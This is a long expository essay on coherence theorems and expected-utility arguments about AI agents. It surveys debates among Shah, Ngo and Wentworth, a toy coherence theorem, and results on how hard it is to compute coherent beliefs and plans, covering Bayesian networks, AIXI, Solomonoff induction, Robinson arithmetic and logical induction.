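Richard Ngo took up the dispute in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019). He thought Shah was broadly right but that the issue was more complicated. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms concern hypothetical choices, at a single moment, between gambles with known odds. Yudkowsky's forecast is about what we will see machines do over time, when they have imperfect information. Ngo asked what coherence could mean for behaviour of that kind.

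The agent might have preferences about states, meaning snapshots of the world at a moment. A traveller like Omohundro's, who pays $50 for each of the three legs of a circular trip from San Francisco, is then incoherent, but so are some people with reasonable aims. An author might want at least one person to read her book in every year of the next thousand, and there might be no snapshot with enough information to show whether that happened. Shah gave the example of a musician who wants to play a whole song, and wouldn't be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely believing they had played the rest.

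Alternatively, the agent could have preferences about trajectories, which are complete histories of the world. This allows for the author and the musician, but also for a traveller who likes going in circles and, by Shah's construction, for every other behaviour.

Ngo argued that even preferences about states exclude very little in practice. An agent can do anything if it is indifferent between all states or has strange enough beliefs. The traveller, for example, may have expected to find treasure in each city. Nobody returns to exactly the same state either, since the traveller gets back to San Francisco older and with new memories. If someone refuses an ice cream and accepts the same offer a second later, we call this inconsistent only because we ignore the difference that a second makes, and no axiom requires a machine to ignore it.

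Ngo concluded that we should stop using formal coherence to predict behaviour and instead talk about "goal-directedness", which is openly subjective. He later added in a note that he was no longer confident his two definitions were useful, though he still stood by the general argument.

One reader proposed fixing this by grouping together all histories that no optimising process in our world, such as evolution or a company training a machine, would ever treat differently. Nothing is likely to select for twitching in one particular random order, so all the random orders belong to one group, and no utility function over groups can single out the robot's order. Ngo replied that this relies on facts about which goals to expect, and that arguing from coherence then doesn't help much. He is right that the grouping has to come from outside the theorem. But once we have it, the traveller's circular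 trip counts as a waste of $150 again, so arguing from coherence is still somewhat useful.

In a more recent exchange, one commenter argued that Shah's objection fails in practice, because training that grades a machine on later results will penalise strategies that go in circles, and so eliminate any preference for going in circles. Another made the same division clearer by replying that the argument has two steps. The first is to show that the machine cares about outcomes, and the second is to show what a capable machine that cares about outcomes will do. Training may well establish the first step, but coherence doesn't, which was all Shah had claimed.

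### Where Shah and Wentworth agreed

Wentworth considered it very misleading to say that all behaviour maximises expected utility. In his view, a coherence theorem starts with a notion of resources or outcomes and derives expected utility from it. We can fit the result to any system only by choosing a trivial notion of outcomes, such as complete histories. If we fix the outcomes without looking at the behaviour, the expected-utility description can be wrong for a given system.

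His example was the bacterium *E. coli* swimming in search of food. Suppose we decide in advance that it needs sugar and has limited energy. If it uses three units of energy to get a unit of sugar in one place but passes up a unit that would take only two elsewhere, it could have had the same amount of sugar for less energy. A bacterium could therefore fail the test that Yudkowsky applied to the hospital administrator's budget.

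Shah agreed that for any particular system it will often be obvious what counts as a limited resource, and that the theorems then have content. He was objecting to a much more abstract argument, which concludes that a machine is dangerous from the premise that it is intelligent or coherent, without assuming anything else about the machine or the world. Wentworth accepted that this argument fails and wrote that he and Shah basically agreed, but he still thought many readers had wrongly concluded that useful applications of coherence are rare.

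Shah also conceded that the claim isn't vacuous if we know what a system would have done in other circumstances. He didn't have to concede this, because his step-by-step utility function already fits a complete policy, including the agent's responses to events that never happen. Knowing those responses keeps the claim from being vacuous only if we also restrict what the utility function can be about.

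### A toy theorem

In *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, Wentworth and David Lorell (2024) prove a result with such a restriction. At each of a fixed number of steps, the agent sees which of several states the world is in and chooses an action. The state and action together determine the next state. Only the final state has value.

If all final states are equally valuable, every policy is trivially optimal. The theorem is that some policies are optimal only in this case, and that these are exactly the policies whose choices are inconsistent in a way that links all the final states.

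A boat has two days to sail between three harbours, North, East and West. Each day it can stay where it is or sail to either of the other two harbours, and its owner cares only about where it ends up.

| The boat's policy | Where it ends if it starts at North, East or West | Final values for which the policy is optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Always stay | North, East or West | Only equal values |
| Stay on day one, sail to East on day two | East in every case | Any with no harbour better than East |
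| Always sail on, from North to East, East to West, and West to North | West, North or East | Only equal values |

A boat that always stays put chooses North over East when it starts at North, and East over North when it starts at East. If both choices are optimal, each harbour must be at least as good as the other, so they are equally good. By the same reasoning, West is as good as either of them.

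The boat that waits a day and then sails to East makes the same choices on day one, but they do no harm because it still reaches East. Inconsistent choices matter only when they lead to different final states. The proof accounts for this by working backwards, giving each harbour at the end of day one the value of the best final harbour the boat can still reach from it. If East is worth 1 and the others 0, every harbour is worth 1 at the end of day one, so the boat can wait anywhere.

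Circular choices must count as inconsistent too. Suppose one day is left, and from each harbour the boat can only stay or sail to the next, going from North to East, East to West, or West to North. A boat that always sails never faces the same pair of harbours twice, so it never reverses a choice. But its policy is optimal only if East is at least as good as North, West as East, and North as West, which again makes all three equally good.

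The theorem excludes less than it may seem to. If we add a fourth harbour, South, which the boat can reach from anywhere but would always leave for North, the boat still goes round the other three for ever. The theorem no longer rules out its policy, which is optimal for an owner who values North, East and West at 1 and South at 0. In the same way, circular tastes in pizza would fit a diner who finds all three toppings equally good and dislikes anchovies, because the theorem doesn't assume that the diner cares about the penny.

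### What the toy theorem adds

The older representation theorems assume axioms about preferences, and money pumps need someone to make the offers. Wentworth and Lorell need neither, so they reject the common objection that nobody will really try to pump money out of a machine. If a policy fails their test, then for any unequal values there is a starting point from which it ends in a worse state than one it could have reached. This conclusion about loss is of the general kind that Thornley found missing from the theorems he examined in *There are no coherence theorems*.

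But the toy theorem takes numerical values as given, as Wald's does, so it doesn't answer Thornley's argument about completeness. An owner who has never settled how the three compare might leave the boat wherever it is. The theorem correctly implies that no unequal values fit this policy, but the owner hasn't ended up with anything they like less than an alternative. Wentworth and Lorell reply to such objections that coherence concerns the preferences an agent reveals by its choices, whatever other preferences it has. Their reply defends the mathematics, but not the claim that the owner has lost something.

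One commenter on *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* also complained that assuming values for outcomes skips the main step, since coherence theorems usually derive those values from preferences. Wentworth answered that he wanted to describe what it takes to influence parts of the world far from the agent in space or time. He used to say that coherence has content once we specify resources, but now prefers to say that it has content for faraway goals.

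The theorem depends on this distance, because if the agent could also receive rewards along the way, we could choose rewards large enough to make any policy optimal, as in Shah's construction. Wentworth and Lorell compare goals to electric charges. An electric field can have any shape if charges are put in the right places, but only certain shapes are possible in empty space. The theorem allows an agent to care about several moments, provided they are separated by long stretches without reward.

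This leaves out many ordinary people. A commenter on Wentworth's related work gave the example of Bob, who wants to get out of debt eventually and to act with honour throughout. He makes long-term plans, but he also values things that happen at every step, as Ngo's musician does.

Distance alone isn't enough either. Suppose the boat always starts at North and carries a logbook that harbour officials stamp each day. After two days there are nine possible logbooks, each produced by only one route. If the logbook is part of the final state, any route is optimal for an owner who wants the logbook it produces. Wentworth agreed with a commenter that the theorem is trivial whenever the agent always starts in the same place and no two routes lead to the same state.

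Ngo's point that nobody returns to quite the same state applies here too. In principle, a wish never to lie could be rewritten as a wish about the exact speeds of air molecules in 2050, because every lie disturbs the air. The same commenter called this an irrelevant technicality, since many routes lead to the same result as far as anyone can measure. That is reasonable, but it means the theorem's content comes from treating some differences between states as unimportant.

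An agent that remembers what it has turned down, like the one in Thornley's defence against money pumps, is a practical example. The agent in the theorem remembers only what is in the state. If the state includes the rejected options, two histories that end with the same possessions can end in different states, and the agent can choose differently after each without being inconsistent.

The toy theorem's largest omission is uncertainty. Wentworth and Lorell say their proof fails completely if the agent can't observe the whole state, and they would like a theorem that derives the agent's probabilities along with its values. De Finetti had already derived probabilities from bets, and Wald from losses, so the toy theorem achieves less than they did in this respect. The theorem does extend to policies that are only nearly optimal. If the boat that always stays put comes within 1 point of the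 best possible result from every harbour, no two harbours can differ in value by more than 1 point.

### Checking stored values

A few months earlier, in *Coherence of Caches and Agents*, Wentworth (2024) had approached the same idea through computer programs. A cache stores results so that a program doesn't have to calculate them again. In the Fibonacci sequence each number is the sum of the two before it, so if a cache contains 3, 5 and 11 in a row, we can detect an error without checking the other entries.

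He then describes a game in which a player has a whole number from 0 to 99 and ten turns to change it. From 23, the permitted moves lead to 23, 25, 22 or 70. Only the final number earns points. A good player can store, for each number at each turn, the best final score still possible. The value stored for 23 at turn five must equal the highest of the values stored for 23, 25, 22 and 70 at turn six. This rule, called a Bellman equation, holds whichever final numbers earn points, so an observer can check for mistakes without knowing the player's goal.

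A system whose stored values fail this check can still be maximising a utility function over final states, contrary to what Wentworth says. If someone doubled every value stored for turn six, the equation between turns five and six would fail, but the values would stay in the same order, so the player would make the same moves.

The check also rules nothing out if the player can earn points along the way. Wentworth showed, in reply to a reader, that suitable short-term rewards can justify any set of stored values. For example, if a number has a stored value of 10 and a move leads to one with a stored value of 7, an immediate reward of 3 makes up the difference.

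He also considers an agent that always trades a cookie for a carrot, a carrot for a pizza and a pizza for a cookie. If an agent may do anything when two options are tied, these trades are consistent with valuing all three foods equally. If it must choose at random between tied options, no set of values fits, because this agent always makes the same trades. The strength of the result therefore depends on a convention about ties. Like the toy theorem, the argument leaves out probability.

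### Other attempts

These results are part of a longer search. *Let's look for coherence theorems*, by a user called Valdes, is dated 7 May 2023 on LessWrong, eleven weeks after Thornley's post. LessWrong also lists two posts from spring 2022 whose titles describe parts of what the toy theorem lacks: Wentworth's request for an explanation of how coherent decisions made with different information imply conditioning, and Thomas Kwa's *Deriving Conditional Expected Utility from Pareto-Efficient Decisions*.

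No clear successor to the toy theorem has appeared among the posts most closely associated with the subject. In May 2026, LessWrong's page on coherence arguments listed fifteen posts, none from 2025 or 2026. The page is incomplete and omits the April 2026 post on Savage's axioms, but that post takes the axioms as given. Other researchers have tried to infer from an agent's performance what its internal structure must contain.

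## How much computation would full coherence take?

An agent that is indifferent between all outcomes is perfectly coherent without computing anything, because every action maximises its expected utility. Shah's twitching robot is also coherent with almost no computation. Yudkowsky's claim in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* that perfect coherence is usually impossible to compute must therefore be about agents that want something in particular, such as fruit, money or saved lives.

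Coherent beliefs can also take little computation. Suppose an agent has to state a probability for every sentence built from 300 claims using "and", "or" and "not". If it is certain that all 300 claims are true, it can work out whether any sentence is true in that one case and answer 1 or 0. Its answers are always coherent, so nobody can make a Dutch book against it, though it will lose a lot of money if one of the claims is false.

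Coherence takes a lot of computation when an agent has definite goals and is uncertain about many things at once. The probability axioms also require logical omniscience, which means being certain of every logical consequence of one's beliefs. This is easy for an agent that is already certain about everything, but hard for one that believes a few axioms and has to work out what follows from them.

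### Storing beliefs and checking them

A complete set of probabilities for n yes-or-no claims gives a probability to each of the 2^n possible combinations of answers. Specifying it takes 2^n − 1 numbers, because the probabilities must add up to 1 and so the last one follows from the rest. Three claims take 7 numbers, but 300 claims take about 2 × 10^90, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

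An agent can often use a shorter description. If it treats the 300 claims as independent, it needs only 300 numbers. A Bayesian network (or belief network) records how each claim depends directly on a few others. If no claim depends directly on more than three others, 300 × 8 = 2,400 numbers are enough. It is harder to compute answers from a short description, or to check whether any complete description fits a set of stated probabilities.

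Computer scientists judge the difficulty of a problem by how fast the time needed to solve it grows with its size. A problem is in the class NP if a computer can check a proof of any "yes" answer in polynomial time. It is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is both NP-hard and in NP. Nobody has found a polynomial-time method for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

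Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou (1988), in *Probabilistic Satisfiability*, studied how to check whether the probabilities an agent gives to several sentences could all come from a single probability distribution over the 2^n possibilities. By de Finetti's theorem, they could exactly when an agent that trades using those probabilities as prices is safe from a Dutch book.

The computer scientist Nils Nilsson, who proposed the problem, gave an example. An agent assigns a probability of 0.8 to A, 0.3 to B, and 0.6 to "if A, then B". The conditional is false only when A is true and B is false, so that case must have a probability of 0.4. This leaves 0.4 of A's 0.8 for the case where A and B are both true, which is more than the 0.3 the agent assigned to B.

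With many sentences, the problem is NP-complete. It stays NP-complete even if each sentence contains at most two claims (or their negations) joined by "or", although such sentences are easy to check when they have no probabilities attached. The proof uses the problem of colouring a graph with three colours, which is equivalent to fitting exams into three time slots so that no student has two exams at once.

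Suppose there are 100 exams, and the agent gives each exam a probability of 1/3 of being in the morning, 1/3 of being in the afternoon and 1/3 of being in the evening. It is certain that no exam takes up two slots, and that two exams with a student in common never share a slot. These probabilities are consistent if and only if a workable timetable exists:

- If there is a timetable, the agent can move every morning exam to the afternoon, every afternoon exam to the evening and every evening exam to the morning. Doing this twice gives three timetables in all, and a probability of 1/3 for each of them produces the stated numbers.
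- If the numbers are consistent, some possibility has a positive probability. Each exam has exactly one slot in that possibility, because its three slots exclude one another and their probabilities add up to 1. No two clashing exams share a slot, so the possibility is a timetable.

The difficulty is mostly in finding a set of possibilities that produces the agent's stated probabilities, rather than in storing it. Georgakopoulos and colleagues show that if m stated probabilities are consistent, some set of at most m + 1 possibilities is enough to produce them. An agent with 1,000 stated probabilities would therefore need to list at most 1,001 of the 2 × 10^90 possibilities, and anyone could check the list quickly.

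Nobody knows of a similarly short proof that works for every incoherent agent. A Dutch book is a list of stakes, one for each sentence, but to be sure that it works, the bookmaker has to rule out every possibility in which the agent breaks even or wins. Looking for such a possibility is a maximum satisfiability problem, in which each sentence has a weight and the goal is to maximise the total weight of the true sentences. This problem is also NP-complete, even with two claims per sentence. An agent might therefore be open to a Dutch book that no bookmaker could recognise in a reasonable time.

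This supports Yudkowsky's suggestion that humans may be unable to detect a machine's incoherence, but only for flaws that involve many claims. Nilsson's example can be checked with a few lines of arithmetic. Georgakopoulos and colleagues' method can check the probabilities in polynomial time if no sentence involves more than two claims and the links between claims never form a loop.

### Getting a probability out of a network

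An agent that represents its beliefs as a Bayesian network has consistent beliefs, because every such network defines a valid probability distribution. But the agent still has to calculate the probabilities it needs from the network, and Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that this is NP-hard.

Suppose the agent's network contains 300 fair coins and a claim that is true when the coins meet a long list of conditions, such as "coin 1 is heads or coin 7 is tails". The probability of the claim is the fraction of the 2^300 possible sequences that meet every condition. That probability is above zero if and only if at least one sequence meets them all. Determining whether such a sequence exists is the satisfiability problem, the best-known NP-complete problem.

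The coin example also shows that the amount of computation depends on the standard of coherence. The agent that was certain of all 300 claims would give away a ticket that pays $1 if any of them is false, like the earlier agent that gave away tickets on snow. To avoid this dominated strategy, an agent must give every possibility a positive probability. It must then give a sentence zero probability exactly when no possibility makes it true, so its answers would solve the satisfiability problem. For an agent that has to price every sentence, avoiding sure losses can take almost no computation, while avoiding all dominated strategies is NP-hard.

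An estimate would be enough for most agents. Simulating the 300 coins 10,000 times would usually give the probability of the claim to within one percentage point. But simulation can fail when the agent has evidence to take into account. Suppose it learns that the coins met every condition, and wants to know how likely it is that coin 1 landed heads. If only a few of the 2^300 sequences meet the conditions, the simulation will almost certainly not produce any of them.

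In 1993 Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved that even a rough estimate is NP-hard in such cases. An estimate that is always off by less than 0.5 would be enough to solve the satisfiability problem:

1. Estimate the probability that coin 1 landed heads, supposing that the coins met every condition. Fix coin 1 as heads if the estimate is above 0.5 and as tails otherwise.
2. If every successful sequence starts with heads, the true probability is 1, so the estimate is above 0.5 and the choice is right. The same goes for tails. If some successful sequences start with heads and others with tails, either choice will do.
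3. Fix each of the other coins in the same way, taking the earlier choices as given.
4. Check whether the final sequence meets the conditions. If it doesn't, no sequence does.

Dagum and Luby (1997) point out in *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference* that the result concerns networks with conditional probabilities arbitrarily close to zero. The coin network is an example, since the final claim cannot be true if a condition fails. Dagum and Chavez (1993) identify in *Approximating Probabilistic Inference in Bayesian Belief Networks* a class of networks for which a program can find good estimates in polynomial time.

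These results all describe the worst case. If NP-hard problems have no fast solution, as most computer scientists believe, then no fast method works on every network. Many networks are still easy. For instance, exact answers can be computed quickly when the links between claims form a tree. An agent could stay coherent by using only networks of this kind, but its beliefs would then be less accurate. If three witnesses all got their story from the same newspaper, an agent that has to treat them as independent will be far too confident in the story, even if its beliefs are coherent.

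### Planning without seeing everything

Omohundro estimates that an agent with 10 possible inputs, 10 actions and 20 moments would need 2 × 10^41 steps in a world where anything that happened earlier might matter. If each input reveals the complete state of the world, the agent needs only 20,000 steps. It works backwards from the last moment and stores the best action for each state. For each of the 20 moments, it considers 10 states, 10 actions and 10 possible next states.

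In *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987), Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis studied Markov decision processes, which are planning problems where only the current state and action affect what happens next. Finding the best plan takes polynomial time if the agent can see the state, but is PSPACE-complete if the agent sees only clues to it. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and they are at least as hard as NP-complete problems.

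The boat's captain would be in this position in fog. If two harbours look alike, the best course may depend on every landmark the captain has seen since setting out, and the number of possible histories multiplies with each day. Exhaustive search needs little memory, because it stores only the history it is currently examining, but it takes a very long time.

*On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) cites a result that the problem is PSPACE-complete even if no action changes the hidden state, as when a doctor orders tests before making a diagnosis. So the captain's actions are not the main source of the difficulty.

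Finding the best policy can be hard even when the agent can see the full state of the world. If 300 yes-or-no variables describe the world, it has 2^300 states, and the method of working backwards has to visit all of them. *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems* analyses such cases. When the description of the world is very compact, it has been proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can find the best policy, whether or not P equals NP.

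### Why no program can have coherent beliefs about arithmetic

A computer could solve any of these problems if we gave it enough time. Beliefs about whole numbers raise a different difficulty.

First-order sentences use "for every" and "there is" as well as "and", "or" and "not". Robinson arithmetic, which Raphael Robinson introduced in 1950, consists of seven such sentences about zero, counting, addition and multiplication. One says that zero doesn't come after any number, and another says that adding zero to a number leaves it unchanged. The seven sentences together are much weaker than the arithmetic mathematicians normally use. We can join them with "and" to make a single sentence, Q.

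A coherent assignment gives every first-order sentence a probability, and gives every logical truth probability 1. If two sentences exclude each other, the probability that either is true is the sum of their probabilities. The assignment is computable if a program can calculate each probability to any desired accuracy. The theorem is that no computable coherent assignment gives Q a positive probability.

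Suppose one did, and call it P. We could then use it to build a theory, T, as follows:

1. Start with T containing only Q, and put all first-order sentences in a list.
2. Take the next sentence on the list, S. The probabilities P(T and S) and P(T and not S) add up to P(T), which is positive, so at least one of them must be positive.
3. Calculate both to more and more decimal places until one of them is definitely above zero. This has to happen eventually, because a program can always confirm that one computable number is greater than another when it is, as Leike and Hutter note.
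4. Add S to T if P(T and S) was the one found to be positive, and otherwise add its negation. Either way, T still has a positive probability. Return to step 2.

T is consistent at each stage, because a contradiction would have probability zero. In the end it contains every sentence or its negation, so it is complete. It is also decidable, because we can run the procedure until it reaches a given sentence and see whether that sentence is added. But in 1953 Alfred Tarski, Andrzej Mostowski and Robinson published a proof that no consistent and complete theory containing Robinson arithmetic is decidable, so P cannot exist.

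We can see why their result is true by running a program on its own text. If a program stops, Robinson arithmetic can prove what it outputs and refute any claim that it outputs something else. Suppose T were decidable. We could then write a program, D, that reads a program's text and checks whether T contains the sentence "this program, run on its own text, outputs 0". D outputs 1 if T contains the sentence and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose we run D on its own text. If D outputs 0, Robinson arithmetic proves the sentence, so T contains it and D should have output 1. If D outputs 1, Robinson arithmetic refutes the sentence, so T doesn't contain it and D should have output 0.

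The theorem does allow a computable agent to be uncertain about many things. For example, an agent could believe that coin tosses decided how many objects the world contains. The world has one object if the first toss lands heads, two if the first heads comes on the second toss, and so on, and every arrangement of that many objects is equally likely. To find the probability of a sentence to within 0.1%, the agent can check the sentence in every possible world of up to ten objects, because larger worlds have a combined probability of 1 in 1,024. But Robinson arithmetic is true only if there are infinitely many objects, so this agent gives it a probability of zero.

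An agent could also avoid the problem by assigning probabilities to only some sentences. For any finite list of sentences, there is a coherent table of probabilities that gives Q as high a probability as we like. But no program can keep extending such a table forever without eventually making it incoherent.

Settling for approximate coherence doesn't help an agent that is certain of Robinson arithmetic. Suppose a program gives every sentence a number within 0.49 of a coherent probability. Let D output 1 if the number for its sentence is above 0.5, and 0 otherwise. The sentence must have a probability of exactly 1 or 0, so the number falls on the correct side of 0.5 and the same contradiction follows. A program that assigns 0.5 to every sentence is never off by more than 0.5, and no program can guarantee a smaller error.

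However, a program can approach coherence by revising its verdicts. It could start with Robinson arithmetic and go through the list of sentences, accepting each one unless it conflicts with those already accepted. It can't check for conflicts in advance, so it keeps searching for contradictions and corrects its verdicts whenever it finds one. Its verdict on each sentence changes only finitely many times, and the final verdicts form a complete and consistent theory. But the program has no general way to determine whether its current verdict on a sentence is final. Logical induction, a method published in 2016, also becomes coherent only in the limit.

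Bounded agents, which have limited time and memory, can be incoherent even on questions much easier than undecidable sentences. Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent* describes an agent that considers a theorem with and without a helpful lemma. Suppose we ask an agent how likely it is that 8,633 is not prime, and it says 75% because it has no time to look for factors. We then ask how likely it is that 8,633 is not prime and equals 89 × 97. The agent checks the multiplication and says 100%. It has given two claims together a higher probability than it gave one of them alone, without learning anything about the outside world.

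### Ties between options

Even if an agent has complete preferences and can compute every utility as accurately as it likes, it may be unable to tell whether it prefers one option to another or is indifferent between them.

Let p be any program. Option A is worth 1, plus a bonus of 2^−t if p stops after t steps with an output of 0. Option B is worth 1, plus the same bonus if p stops after t steps with an output of 1. The agent can work out both utilities to within a millionth by running p for 20 steps. If p never stops, the options are exactly equal, but no program can confirm that they are equal in every such case. A program that could do so could be used to solve the halting problem, which is to decide whether any given program ever stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve it.

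No program can always pick one of the best options, even though the agent is free to choose either option when they are tied. If we had such a program, we could write a p that simulates its choice between these two options, then outputs 1 if the choice is A and 0 if it is B. Whichever option the program picked would then be the worse one.

The agent loses almost nothing from this failure, because p has to run for at least as long as the simulation, which makes the bonus tiny. An agent that accepts a loss of up to a millionth can run p for 20 steps and choose based on what it has seen. Leike and Hutter use the same method more generally, calculating the value of each action to within half the permitted loss and taking the action with the highest estimate.

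### Solomonoff induction and AIXI

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed an ideal method of prediction that considers every program that could have produced the data so far. His prior, M, gives a string of symbols the probability that a universal computer (one that can run any program) would produce output beginning with that string if it were fed random bits. A particular 10-bit program has a weight of 2^−10, or about a thousandth, and a particular 20-bit program has a weight of about a millionth, so simple explanations count for more.

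If some computable process generates the data, the predictions of Solomonoff induction converge on the correct probabilities. Leike and Hutter add that convergence is fast. If a predictor that knows the process makes E errors, Solomonoff induction makes at most E plus a multiple of the square root of E.

No program can learn to predict every computable sequence of zeros and ones. Given any program that computes probabilities for the next symbol, we can use it to generate a sequence by always choosing the symbol it rates less likely. This sequence is computable, but the program never gives the correct next symbol a probability above 50%.

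A program can still approach M from below. It runs more and more programs for longer, and adds each program's weight to the total once that program's output begins with the right string. But some programs may run for a billion steps before they produce anything, so the total might be far too low, and there is no general way to tell whether it is.

M isn't even coherent as it stands. Some programs stop, or run for ever without producing another symbol, so their weight counts towards neither 0 nor 1 as the next symbol. If the data are certain to continue, an agent that set its prices using M would turn down some guaranteed gains, like the earlier agent whose weights added up to only 0.9.

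There are two ways to repair this, and the resulting priors differ in how far they are from being computable. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) classifies the versions of the prior by their computability. Solomonoff's own repair divides the weights for the possible next symbols by their total. The result is limit computable, meaning that a program can make a series of guesses that converges on the right answer. The other repair discards every program that doesn't go on producing symbols forever. The result isn't limit computable, because identifying those programs is harder than the halting problem.

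Marcus Hutter's AIXI, proposed in 2000, adds goals to Solomonoff's method. It considers every environment that a program could at least approximate from below, gives more weight to simpler ones, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. It usually discounts later rewards to keep the total finite.

Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI is not computable, no matter which universal computer defines its weights. If a program could compute AIXI's choices, we could build an environment that uses the program to predict what AIXI will do. The environment would give no reward as long as AIXI did what the program predicted, and the maximum reward of 1 at every step after AIXI first did anything else.

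Suppose AIXI initially gives this environment a weight of 0.001. It learns to predict the rewards from its own behaviour, so after enough rewards of zero it expects an average reward of less than 0.001 if it continues as before. But the environment still fits everything AIXI has seen, so a single departure from the predicted behaviour would bring an expected reward of at least 0.001. AIXI should therefore depart from that behaviour, which means the program didn't compute its choices.

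Accepting slightly worse choices isn't always enough to make AIXI computable. The weights depend on which universal computer we use, and Leike and Hutter construct one for which even a policy within 1/9 of the best possible value would have to solve the halting problem. With this computer, one environment has a weight of 1/2 and all the others together have a weight of 1/8. In the first environment, the agent has to choose between a steady reward of 1/2 and an option that gives a steady 1 if a certain program halts and nothing if it doesn't. Whether or not the program halts, the wrong choice loses at least 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 in that environment. The other environments can make up at most 1/8 of this, so the agent loses at least 1/8 overall, which is more than the 1/9 allowed.

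Leike and Hutter found a limit computable version of AIXI that makes nearly optimal choices. They compare such a program to an anytime algorithm, which we can stop at any moment for a provisional answer. The answer will be close to correct if the program has run long enough, but we don't know how long that is. In his thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike argues that any ideal of a perfect agent should be limit computable.

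To reach it, they had to change Hutter's definition of AIXI for an endless future, which counted only the rewards in futures that last for ever. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and then ends the environment, while another gives 0.01 and lets the environment continue for ever with no further rewards. An agent that follows the original definition takes the 0.01. The revised definition counts every reward the agent receives, so an agent that follows it correctly takes the 1. The revised definition is also closer to being computable.

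AIXI is extremely difficult to compute because it considers so many environments possible. If an agent knows its environment, and that environment is computable and never ends, a program can find choices as close to the best as we like. Ties between choices may still make an exactly best choice uncomputable.

### Plans with no deadline

Even an agent that knows exactly how its world works can face an undecidable problem. Suppose a safe has a few buttons and no display. Each press changes the hidden state of the lock at random, with known odds. We want to know whether any sequence of presses, however long, would open the safe with a probability above 90%. A computer can check longer and longer sequences, and will eventually find one that meets this threshold if one exists. But if it has found none after checking sequences of up to a billion presses, it can't conclude that none exists.

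*On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning* (Madani, Hanks and Condon, 1999) proves that no program can answer every question of this type. The proof starts from a known result about probabilistic finite automata, which are simple machines, like the lock, with finitely many states and random transitions. It also covers the corresponding approximation problems, so no program can always estimate even roughly how good the best plan is. The journal version, *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems*, extends the result to a broad class of problems in which the agent has no fixed deadline and only probabilistic information about the state of the world.

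Madani and colleagues include problems with discounted rewards. This is compatible with Leike and Hutter's result that nearly best choices are computable in a known environment, because Madani and colleagues ask whether the best plan's value exceeds a threshold. With discounting, a program can calculate that value to any desired accuracy, because rewards in the distant future hardly matter. But if the value exactly equals the threshold, no amount of accuracy will show that it isn't slightly higher. Without discounting, there may be no point after which the agent can safely ignore the future.

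The table separates problems that are impossible only if we require an exact answer from those that remain impossible even if we allow some error.

| Task | Exactly | To within any error we choose | By guesses that eventually converge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between two options with computable utilities | Impossible | Possible | Possible |
| Plan in a known, endless environment with discounting | Impossible | Possible | Possible |
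| Find the success probability of the best plan with no deadline | Impossible | Impossible | Possible |
| Compute Solomonoff's prior | Impossible | Impossible | Possible |
| Act as the revised AIXI would | Impossible | Impossible for some universal computers | Possible for nearly best choices |
| Have coherent beliefs while certain of Robinson arithmetic | Impossible | Impossible for any error below 0.5 | Possible |

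"Possible" here means only that a program exists. Suppose an agent in a known environment values each step 90% as much as the one before, and is willing to lose 1% of the best possible value. Everything after the first 51 steps makes up less than 0.5% of the total, so the agent can ignore it. But with ten possible inputs and ten possible actions at each step, a straightforward search of those 51 steps would have to consider 10^102 sequences.

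## What standard of coherence can a reasoner with limited computation meet?

No program can have fully coherent beliefs about arithmetic, but some programs have more sensible beliefs than others, so we need a weaker standard to compare them. Savage and the philosopher Ian Hacking took up this problem in 1967.

In *Difficulties in the theory of personal probability* (1967), Savage considered a bet on a distant digit of π. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if the 87,653rd digit is a 7. The digit follows from the definition of π, so a coherent agent must price the ticket at $1 or nothing, and it has to calculate the digit to know which. Savage pointed out that the calculation would be wasteful if it cost more than the prize. Most people would pay up to about 10 cents for the ticket without doing any arithmetic.

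Hacking's *Slightly more realistic personal probability*, from the same year, opens with the same example. Hacking proposed weakening the betting argument so that a set of bets counts as a sure loss only if it loses in every possibility the person has not ruled out. Someone who hasn't calculated the digit can't rule out any of its ten values, so they can safely price a ticket on each value at 10 cents.

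But they could also price the ticket on 7 at 91 cents and the other nine at 1 cent each. These prices also add up to $1, so Hacking's test doesn't exclude them. The test allows people to doubt a mathematical fact, but it gives them no reason to price the ticket on 7 at 10 cents rather than 91.

### Beliefs as prices

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a reasoner that publishes a daily price for a share in each sentence of a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic. A share is worth $1 if its sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner must buy and sell shares at these prices. Meanwhile, a separate program called the deductive process slowly proves theorems. On day n, it might list every theorem with a proof of at most n characters.

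Traders are programs that try to make money from the reasoner. On day n, a trader can take a number of steps polynomial in n (such as n² or n³) to work out its orders. Its orders can depend on the prices, but only continuously, so a tiny change in price can't make it switch suddenly from buying to selling.

Some sentences can be neither proved nor refuted, so their shares never pay out. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore value a trader's shares in every plausible world. A plausible world labels each sentence true or false in a way that obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with everything the deductive process has proved so far. Plausible worlds are like Hacking's possibilities, and each new proof can rule some of them out.

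A trader exploits the reasoner if its possible losses are limited but its possible gains are not, counting every day and every world plausible on that day. For example, the trader might never be down by more than $100, yet for any sum, however large, there is a day and a plausible world in which it is up by more. A reasoner is a logical inductor if no polynomial-time trader exploits it.

Suppose a reasoner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the deductive process proves the sentence on day 20, the trader is never down by more than $9.50, the cost of its first 19 shares. From then on it gains 50 cents every day, so it exploits the reasoner.

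A trader can also make money from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose the deductive process has proved "A or B" but can't prove either one separately. If a share of A costs 20 cents and a share of B costs 30 cents, ten shares of each cost $5 and are worth at least $10 in every plausible world.

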